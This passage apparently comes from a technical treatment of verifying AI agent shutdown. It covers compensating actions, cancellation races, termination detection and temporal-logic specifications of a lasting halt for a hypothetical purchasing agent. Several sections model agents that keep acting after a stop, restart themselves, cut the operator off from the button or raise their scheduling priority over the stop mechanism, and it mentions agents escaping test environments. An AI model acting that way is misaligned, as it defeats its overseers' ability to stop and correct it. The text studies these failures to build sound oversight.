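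Once the supplier has delivered the goods and the bank has paid for them, the company can no longer cancel. It can only take a compensating action, such as returning the goods for a refund. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) sets out a general scheme for such actions in databases. A saga is a long job divided into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, and each step Ti that may need undoing has a compensating step Ci. The system guarantees that either all the steps run, or the job stops after some step Tj and the system runs Cj, …, C2, C1, undoing the completed steps in reverse order.

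Compensation reverses what a step accomplished, but it does not necessarily restore the earlier state. If step Ti reserves a seat on a flight, its compensation Ci can subtract one from the number of reservations, but it cannot write back the old number because other customers may have booked seats in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second letter of explanation, and for a cheque by sending the bank a stop-payment message. A step that fires a missile may be impossible to undo.

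They also describe how to abort a saga that runs as several parallel processes. One component handles every request to start a process, so it has a record of the job's full structure. On an abort, it kills all the processes, aborts the unfinished transactions and compensates for the completed ones. A stop mechanism for the purchasing agent could work the same way, with D as the list of processes.

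Compensation is itself work that happens after the stop. If the planner were the only component able to request a refund, it would have to keep running. Soares and colleagues raise a similar problem, in which an agent has begun to construct a building and taking it down would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. The company can avoid this by recording a compensating action for each order in advance and having an employee or a separate program carry it out. The record has to survive the stop, just as Garcia-Molina and Salem require reliable storage for the code of compensating steps so that the system can run them after a crash.

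A compensating step can fail too. If its code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, leaving the system unable to complete the job or undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose keeping an alternative version of the step or having a programmer repair it. They concede that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical.

Completed actions are not pending, so a state can be *halted* before the company has compensated for any of them. But a refund request is a new commitment, so a specification that forbids any order or payment from taking effect after the press needs an exception for approved compensation.

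### The cancellation race

A stop can miss work even when every component functions correctly and the controller has access to an accurate record of running tasks.

1. The controller reads the record and lists three tasks.
2. Task 3 starts task 4.
3. The controller cancels tasks 1, 2 and 3, and all three end.
4. The controller finds that everything on its list has ended and reports success.

Task 4 is still running. A second listing would find it, but by the time the controller cancels task 4, that task may have started task 5. As long as tasks can start other tasks, the controller may never cancel them all by repeating the listing.

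The controller can prevent this by revoking the right to start work before it makes the list. D can then no longer grow, so an accurate list contains every task still running, and each cancellation shortens it. The component that starts tasks has to check permission, start the task and record it as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, a request could pass the permission check just before the revocation and create its task just after the listing.

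Silence triggers add another step at the beginning, which gives the following order:

1. Disarm the silence triggers.
2. Revoke the right to start work.
3. List everything in D.
4. Cancel it.
5. Verify that it has ended.

The triggers come first because revoking the planner's access may cut it off from the network, which would stop its regular signal and start the backup buyer. The planner is still active during this first step and could arm a new trigger, so the revocation has to cover triggers and schedulers as well as programs, and the list has to include any triggers that remain. The controller also needs its own credentials. If only the planner's key can cancel the job at the cloud provider, revoking that key leaves the job running with no way to cancel it.

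Linux developers have dealt with this race. Linux can place programs in control groups, and a kernel patch by Brauner (2021) added a command that kills every process in a group and the groups below it. According to the documentation, the command handles processes that start others during the kill. An early draft by Brauner nevertheless advised callers who needed strict guarantees to freeze the group first, which suspends its processes so they cannot start others. Shakeel Butt later corrected the command by changing the kernel to compare sequence numbers when it creates a task, and to kill the new task if the numbers indicate that a group kill may have happened in the meantime.

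### Messages in transit

A stop mechanism may let some tasks finish instead of cancelling them, for example to avoid leaving an order half recorded. It then has to detect when they have finished. Checking that every program is idle can give the wrong answer when programs communicate over a network.

Suppose the planner sends the price researcher a message and then becomes idle. While the message is in transit, both programs are idle, so a check at that moment finds no activity. When the message arrives, the researcher starts working again. Shankar (2018) states the general rule in the lecture slides *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, which is that an inactive participant becomes active when it receives a message. So a job has terminated only if all participants are idle and no messages are in transit.

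Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, give an algorithm for detecting this condition. It applies to a job that starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks to their neighbours. Each message must eventually receive a signal in return, as an acknowledgement. A machine keeps track of the signals it owes to others and counts the signals it is still waiting for. It follows three rules:

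- A machine that owes no signals sends no messages until it receives one.
- A machine may send most of the signals it owes whenever it likes, but it holds back the last one until it has no more messages to send and is waiting for no signals.
- The last signal goes to the machine whose message first made it active.

In the example, a controller starts the job by messaging the planner, which then messages the price researcher. While that second message is in transit, the planner is still waiting for the researcher's signal, so it cannot send its own last signal to the controller, and the controller does not report that the job has ended. When the researcher finishes, it signals the planner, and the planner signals the controller, which can then correctly report termination.

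Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting machine receives all its signals within a bounded number of steps after the job ends, and that once it has received them all, the job has ended. To prove the second claim, they draw a line from each machine that owes or awaits a signal to the machine that first made it active. These lines cannot form a loop, because a machine was waiting for no signals when it became active. They therefore form a tree with the starting machine at its root. If the starting machine awaits no signals, no line leads to it, so the tree has no other members and no machine is active.

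The algorithm needs no central list of tasks and works on any network, even if machines delegate to each other in circles. Engineers can run it on small networks using *EWD687a* (2021), a specification written in the language TLA+.

The algorithm detects termination but does not cause it, so using it for a stop requires some care. Dijkstra and Scholten assume that each machine sends only finitely many messages, but the worker in version A may renew standing orders forever, in which case the controller would correctly never report termination. A killed program cannot send its remaining signals, so the controller would wait for them indefinitely. The stop mechanism would have to collect the signals the program was waiting for and then send the remaining ones in its place. Scheduled tasks and silence triggers break the first rule because they become active without receiving a message, so the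 algorithm can give a false result unless the stop mechanism removes them first or counts them as active.

### Coordinated shutdown and independent verification

Lu proposes a design that combines many of these measures for environments where companies and researchers evaluate AI agents. In what Lu calls coordinated shutdown, the environment records the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions used for them. When a stopping condition is met, a controller uses these records to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The shutdown covers the agents under evaluation, the agents that help run the evaluation, and everything either group has started. The design requires that none of these can modify the records or the controls. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the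 agent stops.

Lu specifies that the controller must disarm a silence trigger before stopping the agent, but does not prescribe an order for the other steps. Lu mentions revoking access last, and a controller that carried out the steps in that order would be open to the cancellation race.

The design also includes an independent verifier, which checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after the shutdown. Its criteria and records are protected from the agents and the shutdown software, so neither can influence the result. Lu argues that such checks can be much easier than the agent's own task. A simple program can tell whether a process is running without understanding what the process does, so conventional software can check a very capable agent. If unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, the verifier runs afterwards to avoid delaying the shutdown.

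Lu acknowledges incomplete task records as one limitation. They make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated tasks. If the record shows only tasks 1, 2 and 3, a verifier that relies on it will also miss task 4, confirming only that the other three have ended. Lu cautions that verification depends on the quality of its evidence and confirms only the conditions it checks. The verifier should therefore also check sources that the controller did not use, such as the operating system's process list, the cloud provider's job list and the suppliers' records of incoming orders.

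The other limit is that some effects are beyond the evaluator's control. If an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information out of the test environment, shutting it down may not undo the effect. Lu concludes that this makes it even more important to prevent agents from escaping the test environment. A purchasing agent cannot work under the same restriction, because its job is to send orders to other companies. The company using it can still agree with its suppliers in advance that every order can be cancelled within a day, giving the stop mechanism time to withdraw orders the worker has already sent.

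## Writing the formula, from a reachable stop to a lasting halt

Checking AG EF pressed gives the same result for all three versions of the purchasing agent because the formula doesn't include *halted*. A better specification has the form AG(pressed → …). The arrow means "if … then" and AG means "in every reachable state", so whatever follows the arrow must be true whenever a stop order is in force. Several formulas could follow the arrow, but the weaker ones are true of systems that nobody would describe as stopped.

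### A halt that stays possible

The least demanding candidate is AG(pressed → EF halted). It requires that, once the operator has pressed the button, at least one path leads to a halt. If the button only lights a lamp, the formula is false because no path from a pressed state leads to H.

Version A satisfies this formula. The label *pressed* is true in W0, W1 and H. H is already halted, W0 has an arrow to H, and W1 can reach H through W0. But the proof depends on the single arrow from W0 to H, which represents the worker exiting, and nothing forces the worker to exit. The system could keep sending orders for months after the press without violating its specification, because the worker could still exit after the next order.

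Published requirements for AI agents also use EF. Allegrini and colleagues state one of their host-agent properties in English as "It is always possible to reach a state in which the Host Agent replies", but they write the formula as EF(response). A system satisfies a CTL formula if the formula is true in its initial states, so EF(response) requires only that a reply be possible from the start. A host agent that could answer one user and then freeze would satisfy it. The English version needs AG EF(response), which requires that a reply be possible from every state the system can reach.

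### A halt on every path

Replacing EF with AF gives AG(pressed → AF halted), which requires every path from a pressed state to reach a halt. Version A fails, and a verifier would report a path like this one:

R0 → R1 → W1 → W0 → W1 → W0 → …

The planner approves an order, and the operator presses the button before the worker sends it. The worker sends the order, then keeps renewing and sending the standing order for printer paper forever, so the system never reaches H.

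A computer can find an infinite path in finite time because the model has finitely many states. Mitra, in *CTL Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides, demonstrates the method on a microwave oven and the formula AG(Start → AF Heat). The method first turns the formula into a search for a violation. Applied to the purchasing agent, it gives

¬EF(pressed ∧ EG ¬halted)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and EG means "on some path, always". In words, the system cannot reach a pressed state from which some path avoids a halt forever. The verifier checks this as follows:

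1. It discards every halted state. In version A, this leaves R0, R1, W0 and W1.
2. It looks for loops among the remaining states. There are two, R0–R1 and W0–W1. An infinite path through finitely many states has to end up repeating some of them, so a system that avoids a halt forever must end up going round a loop.
3. It marks every state that is on a loop or can reach one without passing through a discarded state. All four states qualify.
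4. It checks whether any marked state is also pressed and reachable. W0 and W1 are, so the formula is false. The route to W1, followed by the loop, is the counterexample.

In Mitra's example, somebody starts the oven with its door open, which causes an error. They can then close and open the door forever without resetting the oven, so it never heats. An engineer might object that no cook would do this, just as the company might object that no worker renews orders forever. Accepting either objection means adding a fairness assumption, which needs its own evidence.

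Version B satisfies AG(pressed → AF halted). Discarding H leaves R0, R1 and W1. The only arrow from W1 led to H, so the only remaining loop is between R0 and R1, where nobody has pressed the button. Version C also passes, because discarding H leaves only R0 and R1.

### A halt that lasts

Version B should not pass, because the supervisor keeps restarting the worker after the press and the system alternates between H and W1. It passes AF halted because that formula requires a halt now or later but puts no condition on what comes after it. Version B looks harmless in the five-state model because the stop mechanism always clears the queue before the worker can send the renewed order. A real worker would sometimes send its order first.

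Requiring repeated halts doesn't help. AG(pressed → AG AF halted) is also true in version B, because another halt is always on the way. The order of the operators has to change:

AG(pressed → AF AG halted)

After a press, every path must now reach a state from which the system is halted and stays halted on every continuation. The verifier first looks for states that satisfy AG halted. Version B has none, because H has an arrow to W1, so the formula fails. In version C, the only arrow from H leads back to H, so H satisfies AG halted. Every press leads to H, so the formula holds. Version A has the same arrow from H to itself, but the formula fails because the path that alternates between W1 and W0 never reaches H. Mitra gives a formula of the same shape, AF AG single token, for a network that may suffer failures but must settle to exactly one token.

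Versions A and B fail in different ways, and neither is simply closer to a proper stop. Version A may never halt but stays halted if it does, while version B always halts but never stays halted. The formula AG(pressed → EF AG halted), which requires only that a lasting halt remain possible, is true in A and false in B. The reverse holds for AG(pressed → AF halted), which requires that every press eventually lead to a halt.

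The formula needs AF because a system may take time to wind down after the press. Without AF, it becomes AG(pressed → AG halted), which requires the system to be halted already in any state where pressed is true. Version C satisfies this stricter formula only because the model treats the press and the halt as a single step. In a more detailed model, the order would arrive while the worker was still running, and that state would be pressed but not halted. AF sets no limit on the delay, so a system that halts ten years after the press satisfies the formula with AF, and any deadline has to be a separate requirement.

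### Permitting an authorised restart

AF AG halted also rules out the company ever using the agent again. Suppose engineers fix the fault that led the operator to press the button, and the company adds a reset to version C. The model then needs one more state, N, in which the planner and worker are off and the queue is empty. The labels *halted* and *reset* are true in N, and *pressed* is false because the operator has just withdrawn the stop order. From H the system can stay in H or move to N, and from N it returns to R0.

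Since H can now lead back to a running system, AG halted is false in H, and AG(pressed → AF AG halted) fails. The system is doing what the company wants, so the formula has to change.

CTL has an operator called until, written U. As Gunter defines it, A[p U q] means that on every path, p holds at all points until the first point at which q holds. A[halted U reset] would therefore keep the system halted until a reset. But it would also require the reset to happen, so the company would have to restart every agent it ever stopped. The weak until, written W, removes this obligation. A[halted W reset] is true if, on every path, the system either stays halted until a reset or stays halted forever. An equivalent formula using the ordinary until is

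¬E[¬reset U (¬halted ∧ ¬reset)]

which means that no path leads to a state that is not halted without a reset on the way. The specification for a lasting halt is then

AG(pressed → AF A[halted W reset])

Version C with a reset satisfies this, because from H the system can only stay there or go to N, where the reset takes place. Because of the AG at the front, the requirement also applies to any later press, even one made after the agent has been running again for a month. The original versions A, B and C have no reset, so for them A[halted W reset] means the same as AG halted. A and B therefore still fail, and C still passes.

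The formula has a loophole, because A[halted W reset] is true in any state labelled *reset*, even if the system is running. Suppose that in version A, a monitoring program detects that the worker has an order to send, classifies this as normal operation and clears the stop order. If we label the next state *reset*, every path from a press leads either to that state or to H, so the formula is true even though the worker keeps sending orders after the press.

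To close the loophole, a second formula allows a reset only after a halt:

AG((pressed ∧ ¬halted) → AX ¬reset)

AX means "in every next state". While a stop order is in force and something is still running, the next step must not be a reset. The monitoring program breaks this rule because it goes straight from W1 to a reset.

Both formulas depend on the label *reset* being true only when an authorised operator has acted. In version B, the supervisor restarts the worker after a halt. If a modeller labelled that restart as a reset, version B would satisfy both formulas. Who can trigger a reset is an assumption of the model, and checking the formulas does not test it.

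### Why "eventually always halted" is weaker

In linear temporal logic, which judges each path separately, the formula F G halted ("eventually always halted") looks almost the same as AF AG halted. A small change to version B shows how the two differ. Suppose that after the press, the supervisor has exactly one restart left and may or may not use it. The part of the model after the press has three states:

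- In H1, everything is off, and the supervisor has one restart left. The system can stay in H1 or move to W.
- In W, the worker is running. The stop mechanism ends it, and the system moves to H2.
- In H2, everything is off, and the supervisor has no restarts left. The system stays there.

From H1, the system either stays there forever, always halted, or moves at some point to W and then to H2, where it remains halted. F G halted is true of both kinds of path, so the system satisfies the linear-time formula.

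AF AG halted is false in H1. On the path that stays in H1 forever, the supervisor never restarts the worker but always could, so no state on that path satisfies AG halted.

AF AG halted implies F G halted. If every path reaches a state from which all continuations are halted, the rest of each path is one of those continuations, so the path stays halted from then on. The converse fails, so AF AG halted is strictly stronger.

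For a stop command, the stronger formula is usually the right one. Someone has to decide when to stop watching the agent, and that is only safe once the system can no longer restart without a reset. F G halted can be true even if the system never reaches that point, because a restart can remain possible without ever happening. Those who, like Lamport, care mainly about what a system actually does could reasonably accept F G halted, since every path has a last restart. In this example, the company can satisfy both views by having the stop mechanism also disable the supervisor, which removes the arrow from H1 to W and makes both formulas true.

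The difference disappears if the specification applies only to finite records of behaviour. Dantas and colleagues found temporal logic in 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed. They define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it by rules for finite sequences. Under such rules, "always eventually halted" and "eventually always halted" both mean "halted in the last recorded state". Version B would then pass if the recording stopped in H and fail if it stopped one step later, in W1.

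### The disconnected button

If somebody cuts the wire to the button, the model has only the states R0 and R1, which alternate forever, and *pressed* is never true. AG(pressed → AF halted), AG(pressed → AF AG halted) and the formula with the weak until all hold in this model, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A verifier could even prove AG(pressed → false), whose "then" part is never true.

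Logicians call a formula that is true in this way vacuously true. The remedy is to require AG EF pressed as well. This formula is not enough by itself, but it checks the assumption behind the others, that a press always remains possible. It is false in R0 and R1 once somebody has cut the wire.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, explain that verifiers give engineers a counterexample to study when a property fails, but most give them nothing when it succeeds, even though success can hide an error in the model or the specification. They build on a method by Beer and colleagues that detects vacuous truth and also produces an "interesting witness", an example of the property being satisfied in a meaningful way.

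Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the aim of such methods as finding properties that hold in a model and would still hold if strengthened. For the stop button, the verifier can replace AF halted with *false* to get AG(pressed → false), which means that nobody ever presses the button. If this stronger formula holds, as it does with the wire cut, the original formula was vacuously true. In version C it fails, and the path that refutes it goes from R0 to H and stays there. This path is also an interesting witness for the original property, since it contains a press followed by a halt.

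This kind of vacuity check cannot replace AG EF pressed. Suppose the button works at first, but the planner can later remove the operator's access to it. The operator can press the button on some paths, so AG(pressed → AF halted) is not vacuous. But AG EF pressed is false, because once the operator loses access, no path leads to a press.

How thoroughly to check for vacuity depends on how long the check takes and whether its results matter. According to Purandare and Somenzi, the algorithm by Beer and colleagues was efficient but worked only for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to richer specifications and examined formulas in finer detail, but did not address whether the extra scrutiny was practical or useful. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms and that engineers do not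 regard every vacuity they find as a problem, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest. The disconnected button is a simpler case, because the check is a single short formula and a failure means that the operator has no way to stop the agent.

### A system that would have stopped anyway

Suppose the purchasing agent shuts itself down permanently at six in the evening, and the button only logs the time of each press. If an operator presses it at nine in the morning, the agent keeps buying for another nine hours. The agent still satisfies AG EF pressed, because the operator can press the button at any time, even after the agent has shut down. It also satisfies AG(pressed → AF AG halted) and the formula with the weak until, because every path reaches a permanent halt whether or not anybody presses the button. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience has the same limitation,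 because the agent shuts down with probability 1 after a request but would also do so without one.

A vacuity check detects this if it strengthens the other half of the formula. Replacing *pressed* with *true* removes the condition and leaves AG AF AG halted, which requires every path to reach a permanent halt, whether or not the button is pressed. If that holds, the proof doesn't depend on the button. This isn't necessarily a fault. A program that compares prices for one minute and then exits can acceptably halt without a press, so engineers may be happy to ignore the vacuity.

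For an agent that is supposed to run until somebody stops it, the specification can include a comparison case:

EG(¬pressed ∧ ¬halted)

This formula, which the verifier checks in the initial state, requires at least one path on which nobody presses the button and the agent never halts. Versions A, B and C all satisfy it by alternating between R0 and R1, but the agent that stops at six does not. If a system has such a path and also halts after every press, pressing the button affects whether it halts. This requirement would be wrong for an agent meant to finish by itself, and a time limit on the stop is a better way to exclude the nine-hour wait.

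### A published property about sub-tasks

Allegrini and colleagues describe the life of a sub-task as a series of states, and their first property for it has the same shape as AG(pressed → AF halted):

AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))

Every sub-task that the host agent creates must eventually complete, fail permanently or be cancelled. Before then, it may fail, wait for a retry or move to a fallback agent, but the property ensures that this does not continue forever. It also ensures that no sub-task waits indefinitely for another's result. An unfinished sub-task can hold up everything that depends on it.

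However, this is not a stop property, because it applies to each sub-task separately and a halt concerns all of them together. On version A's endless path, each standing order the worker sends reaches COMPLETED before the next one begins, so every order satisfies the property even though the worker runs forever. An order that the worker sends after the press also satisfies it, because COMPLETED is one of the three permitted endings.

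Separate formulas make the ERROR and CANCELED endings permanent. The one for cancellation, AG(state = CANCELED → AX(state = CANCELED)), requires a cancelled sub-task to still be cancelled at the next step, and therefore at every later step. The list has no such rule for COMPLETED. The paper treats completion as an ending, but its formulas would allow a model in which a completed sub-task starts again, much as the worker does in version B.

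Two of the properties conflict with stopping a sub-task early. One requires a READY sub-task that needs an outside agent to eventually reach DISPATCHING, and the other requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS. A sub-task canceled in either state would stay in CANCELED, violating the property for that state. Read literally, the two properties require the host agent to hand over a ready sub-task and let it start before anyone can cancel it. This is probably an oversight, since the paper also allows users to cancel sub-tasks at various points, and its property for sub-tasks waiting to go to a fallback agent accepts CANCELED as an outcome. Adding CANCELED to the other two formulas would remove the conflict.

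The property also doesn't specify what happens to remote work, because a sub-task's state is an entry in the host agent's records. Allegrini and colleagues based their models partly on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that AI agents use to call outside tools and services. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), a then-experimental specification for long-running requests, allows the record to differ from the work. When a cancellation request arrives, the party executing the task must change its status to "cancelled" before replying. It "should" also try to stop the execution, but this is not required. The task must keep the "cancelled" status "even if execution continues to completion or fails".

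If the purchasing agent cancelled its catalogue comparison under these rules, the cloud provider could report "cancelled" while its machine kept comparing catalogues. The rule that CANCELED is permanent and the property that every sub-task reaches an ending would both still hold. The provider could also delete the record immediately after the cancellation, leaving the stop mechanism nothing to query.

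According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's July 2026 revision moved tasks into a separate extension and removed the method for listing them, so a stop mechanism now needs its own record of the tasks it may have to cancel. Cancellation in the extension is cooperative, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, which means that the server acknowledges the request with an empty reply and honours it where possible, but the task may still end with a status other than cancelled. A task that runs to completion can now be reported as completed, which is an improvement, but the acknowledgement still shows only that the request arrived.

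Timeouts create a similar gap. Allegrini and colleagues require every call to an outside agent to end eventually, and count a timeout as an ending. A timeout ends the host agent's wait, but the outside agent may receive no signal that the wait is over.

To cover remote work, the world model needs two variables for each remote task x: the state in the host's records, and whether the work has actually ended. A further formula connects them:

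AG(state(x) ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED} → AF AG ended(x))

Proving this requires a description of how the provider's service behaves, and under the 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the proof would fail for any task that kept running indefinitely after cancellation. The published properties are so far requirements for agent systems, without proof that any particular product meets them. Allegrini and colleagues leave it to future work to derive models automatically from code and check them for violations.

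### The formulas side by side

For an agent that should run until somebody stops it, the full specification consists of AG EF pressed, the weak-until formula, the rule against early resets and the comparison case. Version C satisfies all four, with or without a reset. In the table, "vacuous" means a formula is true only because nobody can press the button.

| Formula | A | B | C | C with reset | Disconnected button | Stops at six anyway |
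|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF pressed | true | true | true | true | false | true |
| AG(pressed → EF halted) | true | true | true | true | vacuous | true |
| AG(pressed → AF halted) | false | true | true | true | vacuous | true |
| AG(pressed → AF AG halted) | false | false | true | false | vacuous | true |
| AG(pressed → AF A[halted W reset]) | false | false | true | true | vacuous | true |
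| AG((pressed ∧ ¬halted) → AX ¬reset) | true | true | true | true | vacuous | true |
| EG(¬pressed ∧ ¬halted) | true | true | true | true | true | false |

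## Checking the assumptions behind the proof

Version C of the purchasing agent satisfies the full specification, so a verifier would report that its stop button works. The proof can still mislead a company that relies on it, because the modeller may have excluded paths the real worker can take, getting the button pressed may require the planner's help, or the real system may do things the model has no arrow for.

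### Steps that the scheduler never runs

Version C treats the press and the halt as one step. In practice the stop mechanism is a program that may have to share a processor with the worker it is supposed to stop. A more detailed version C needs an extra state P between the press and H. In P, the operator has pressed the button, the worker is still running, and the stop mechanism is waiting to run. The system moves to H if the operating system's scheduler runs the stop mechanism next, and stays in P if it runs the worker.

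AF halted is now false in P, because on one path the scheduler picks the worker every time. Ordinary schedulers eventually give every waiting program a turn, so engineers can rule out this counterexample with a fairness assumption, which excludes paths on which a step that keeps being possible never happens. The verifier then checks AF halted only on the remaining paths.

CTL already contains a weaker assumption. As van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, point out, it considers only infinite paths, so it takes for granted that a system never gets stuck in a state it could leave. They call this progress. It doesn't help in P, because the worker's own activity counts as progress. Fairness comes in two main strengths, which they define for a task, meaning any chosen set of transitions:

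- Weak fairness: if the task is possible in every state from some point on, it occurs infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: if the task is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions, it occurs infinitely often.

Weak fairness is enough for P, where running the stop mechanism is possible at every moment until it happens.

Suppose, however, that the worker locks the queue while sending an order, and the stop mechanism can act only when the queue is unlocked. Stopping is then possible again and again but never continuously. Weak fairness allows a path on which the stop mechanism's turn always comes while the queue is locked. Strong fairness excludes that path, but a real scheduler may not provide it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in rotation but never serves a customer who repeatedly arrives while she is busy elsewhere and leaves just before she reaches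 his window. They cite a result by Fischer and Paterson that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! memory states, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten windows, a strongly fair scheduler therefore needs at least 3,628,800 states, while a weakly fair one needs 10.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an intermediate assumption: if a request stands permanently and it repeatedly becomes possible to grant it, it will be granted. The rotating clerk satisfies this assumption, as would a lock that keeps waiting programs in a queue, so the stop mechanism should leave a standing request for the lock instead of trying to take it occasionally. If the worker can hold the lock forever, no assumption about the scheduler helps, and the stop mechanism has to work without the lock.

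### A fairness assumption that proves too much

Version A passes if we assume strong fairness for the worker. After a press, version A can alternate between W1 and W0 forever, and the worker can exit each time it is in W0. Exiting is therefore possible infinitely often, so strong fairness excludes every path on which the worker never exits. All remaining paths from a press lead to H, so AG(pressed → AF halted) is true. Weak fairness would not exclude the alternating path, because the worker cannot exit in W1.

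The formula for a lasting halt also becomes true, because the system never leaves H. Version A already satisfied the other three formulas, so it now meets the whole specification, even though its code hasn't changed and nothing makes the worker stop renewing the order for printer paper.

A theorem by van Glabbeek and Höfner explains why this happens. In a system with finitely many states, if strong fairness applies to every transition, a goal that always remains reachable is certain to be reached. The proof is short:

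1. An infinite path through finitely many states visits some state infinitely often. Suppose the shortest route from that state to the goal has n steps.
2. The first of those steps is possible infinitely often, so by strong fairness the system takes it infinitely often.
3. The path therefore also visits a state n − 1 steps from the goal infinitely often.
4. Repeating the argument brings the path to the goal.

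In a model without a reset, every state after a press is still *pressed*. AG(pressed → AF halted) is then equivalent to the generally weaker AG(pressed → EF halted).

The assumption has a defence based on probability. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that strong fairness of transitions proves the same goals as a probabilistic reading, in which every transition has some positive probability and the system must reach the goal with probability 1. If the worker exits with probability 1/1000 each time it is in W0, it will exit with probability 1, after renewing the order 999 times on average. Even if the defence succeeds, few companies would accept that many renewals before a stop. The defence also requires the exit to have a positive probability. If the worker's code contains an exit whose condition is never met, the model has an arrow to H but the real probability of taking it is zero.

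Van Glabbeek and Höfner consider fairness assumptions unwarranted by default. In one of their examples, Bob keeps calling Alice, who can either answer the phone or do something else. Every notion of fairness they survey implies that she eventually answers, but she may have broken up with him and never pick up. They accept fairness assumptions in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel. Without assuming that some messages get through, nobody could prove such a protocol correct, or find its other faults by attempting the proof.

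They recommend a weaker assumption, justness. Under justness, if a step is possible, at least one of the components it needs eventually does something. In their example, a woman in Paris wants to eat a croissant while two people in London talk on the phone endlessly. The callers use nothing she needs, so she eventually eats it. Justness gives sensible results for the purchasing agent. A stop mechanism that has its own processor and needs nothing the worker uses eventually acts. The worker in version A need not exit, because renewing an order also counts as doing something. In state P, where the programs share a processor, justness is too weak, so the proof needs the scheduler to be fair.

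The proof may assume that a trusted scheduler is fair, but not that the AI system being stopped is. A scheduler can be trusted only if the AI system cannot influence it. For example, it cannot be trusted if the AI system can raise its own priority above that of the stop mechanism.

A reviewer can test a proof by listing its fairness assumptions and noting which component's choice each one restricts. The reviewer then deletes every assumption about the planner, the worker or anything they started, and runs the verifier again. If a formula that was true becomes false, the original proof depended on the agent stopping by itself.

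Applying strong fairness to all transitions also restricts the operator. Because she can press the button in R0 or R1, she must eventually press it. AF pressed then becomes true, and the comparison case EG(¬pressed ∧ ¬halted) becomes false, which is a useful warning. An assumption can also exclude too many paths. If the modeller assumed that the worker in version C sends orders forever, no path from a press would satisfy the assumption, and AF halted would be vacuously true. Van Glabbeek and Höfner therefore require every finite history to have at least one fair continuation, the same condition that Lamport places on his possibility proofs.

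### Possible for whom?

A route to a press can exist without the operator being able to follow it. Suppose the stop button sends the planner a message, and the system registers a stop order only when the planner reads its inbox. The relevant states are:

- R: the system is running, and the operator can send the message or wait.
- M: the message is in the inbox, and the planner can read it or carry on working.
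- S: the planner has read the message, *pressed* is true, and the system then halts as in version C.

AG EF pressed is true because S can be reached from both R and M. But the planner takes the last step to S. If it is busy with a long task and never opens its inbox, the operator's clicks have no effect.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic for stating who can bring an outcome about. The model becomes a game in which each component or person is a player, and the players' moves in a state together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move for every possible history. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F p is true in a state if the operator has a strategy that leads to a state where p is true, whatever the other players do. The brackets can also contain a group of players who work together.

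This makes it possible to replace AG EF pressed with a stronger requirement:

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F pressed

The operator must be able to force a press in every reachable state. Versions A, B and C meet this requirement, provided a press takes effect whatever the planner and worker do in the same step, but the inbox version does not.

The two quantifiers of CTL are the extreme cases. With every player in the brackets, the formula means that everyone together can bring p about, which is EF p. With no player in the brackets, p has to come about however everyone acts, which is AF p. So ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted lies in between:

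AF halted implies ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted, which implies EF halted.

If every path leads to a halt, any strategy works. If the operator has a winning strategy, at least one path follows it, and that path reaches a halt. Neither implication works in reverse, as the values before any press show:

| System | EF halted | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted | AF halted | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F AG halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | true | false | false | false |
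| Version B | true | true | false | false |
| Version C | true | true | false | true |
| Version C with the inbox | true | false | false | false |
| Stops at six anyway | true | true | true | true |

AF halted is too strong a requirement before the press because only the agent that stops without being told to satisfies it. After the press, the operator in these models has no more moves, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted and AF halted mean the same thing. AF is therefore appropriate in AG(pressed → AF halted). The last column also requires the halt to continue, which excludes version B.

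Engineers have used EF in this way on real hardware. Alur and colleagues discuss the memory-access protocol of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. Its designers wanted no processor to be permanently blocked from a memory cell, and the published specification required AG(EF read ∧ EF write). That formula guarantees only that a processor can get access if all the others cooperate, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". They replace EF with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F, where a is the processor, to guarantee access whatever the others do.

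The check slightly changes the backward marking used for EF. When only one player moves in each state, the verifier still marks a state where it is the operator's turn if at least one arrow leads to a marked state. If it is someone else's turn, the verifier marks the state only if all its arrows lead to marked states.

In the inbox version, S is marked first. M stays unmarked because it belongs to the planner and has an arrow back to itself. R stays unmarked because its only arrows lead to R and M. Without fairness assumptions, the running time grows much as it does for CTL. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) handles a version of the logic in which the players must reach their goal within a set time.

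Fairness can undermine this test just as it undermines AF. In an example by Alur and colleagues, a train asks a gate controller for permission to enter a crossing, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The train has no strategy that guarantees entry. If the modeller imposes strong fairness on the controller's option to grant, the train can guarantee entry by continuing to ask. Weak fairness makes no difference, because after each denial the train is back outside, where there is no request to grant. The worker's exit in version A has the same structure. Alur and colleagues attach each fairness assumption to a named player, so it is easy to see whose choice it restricts.

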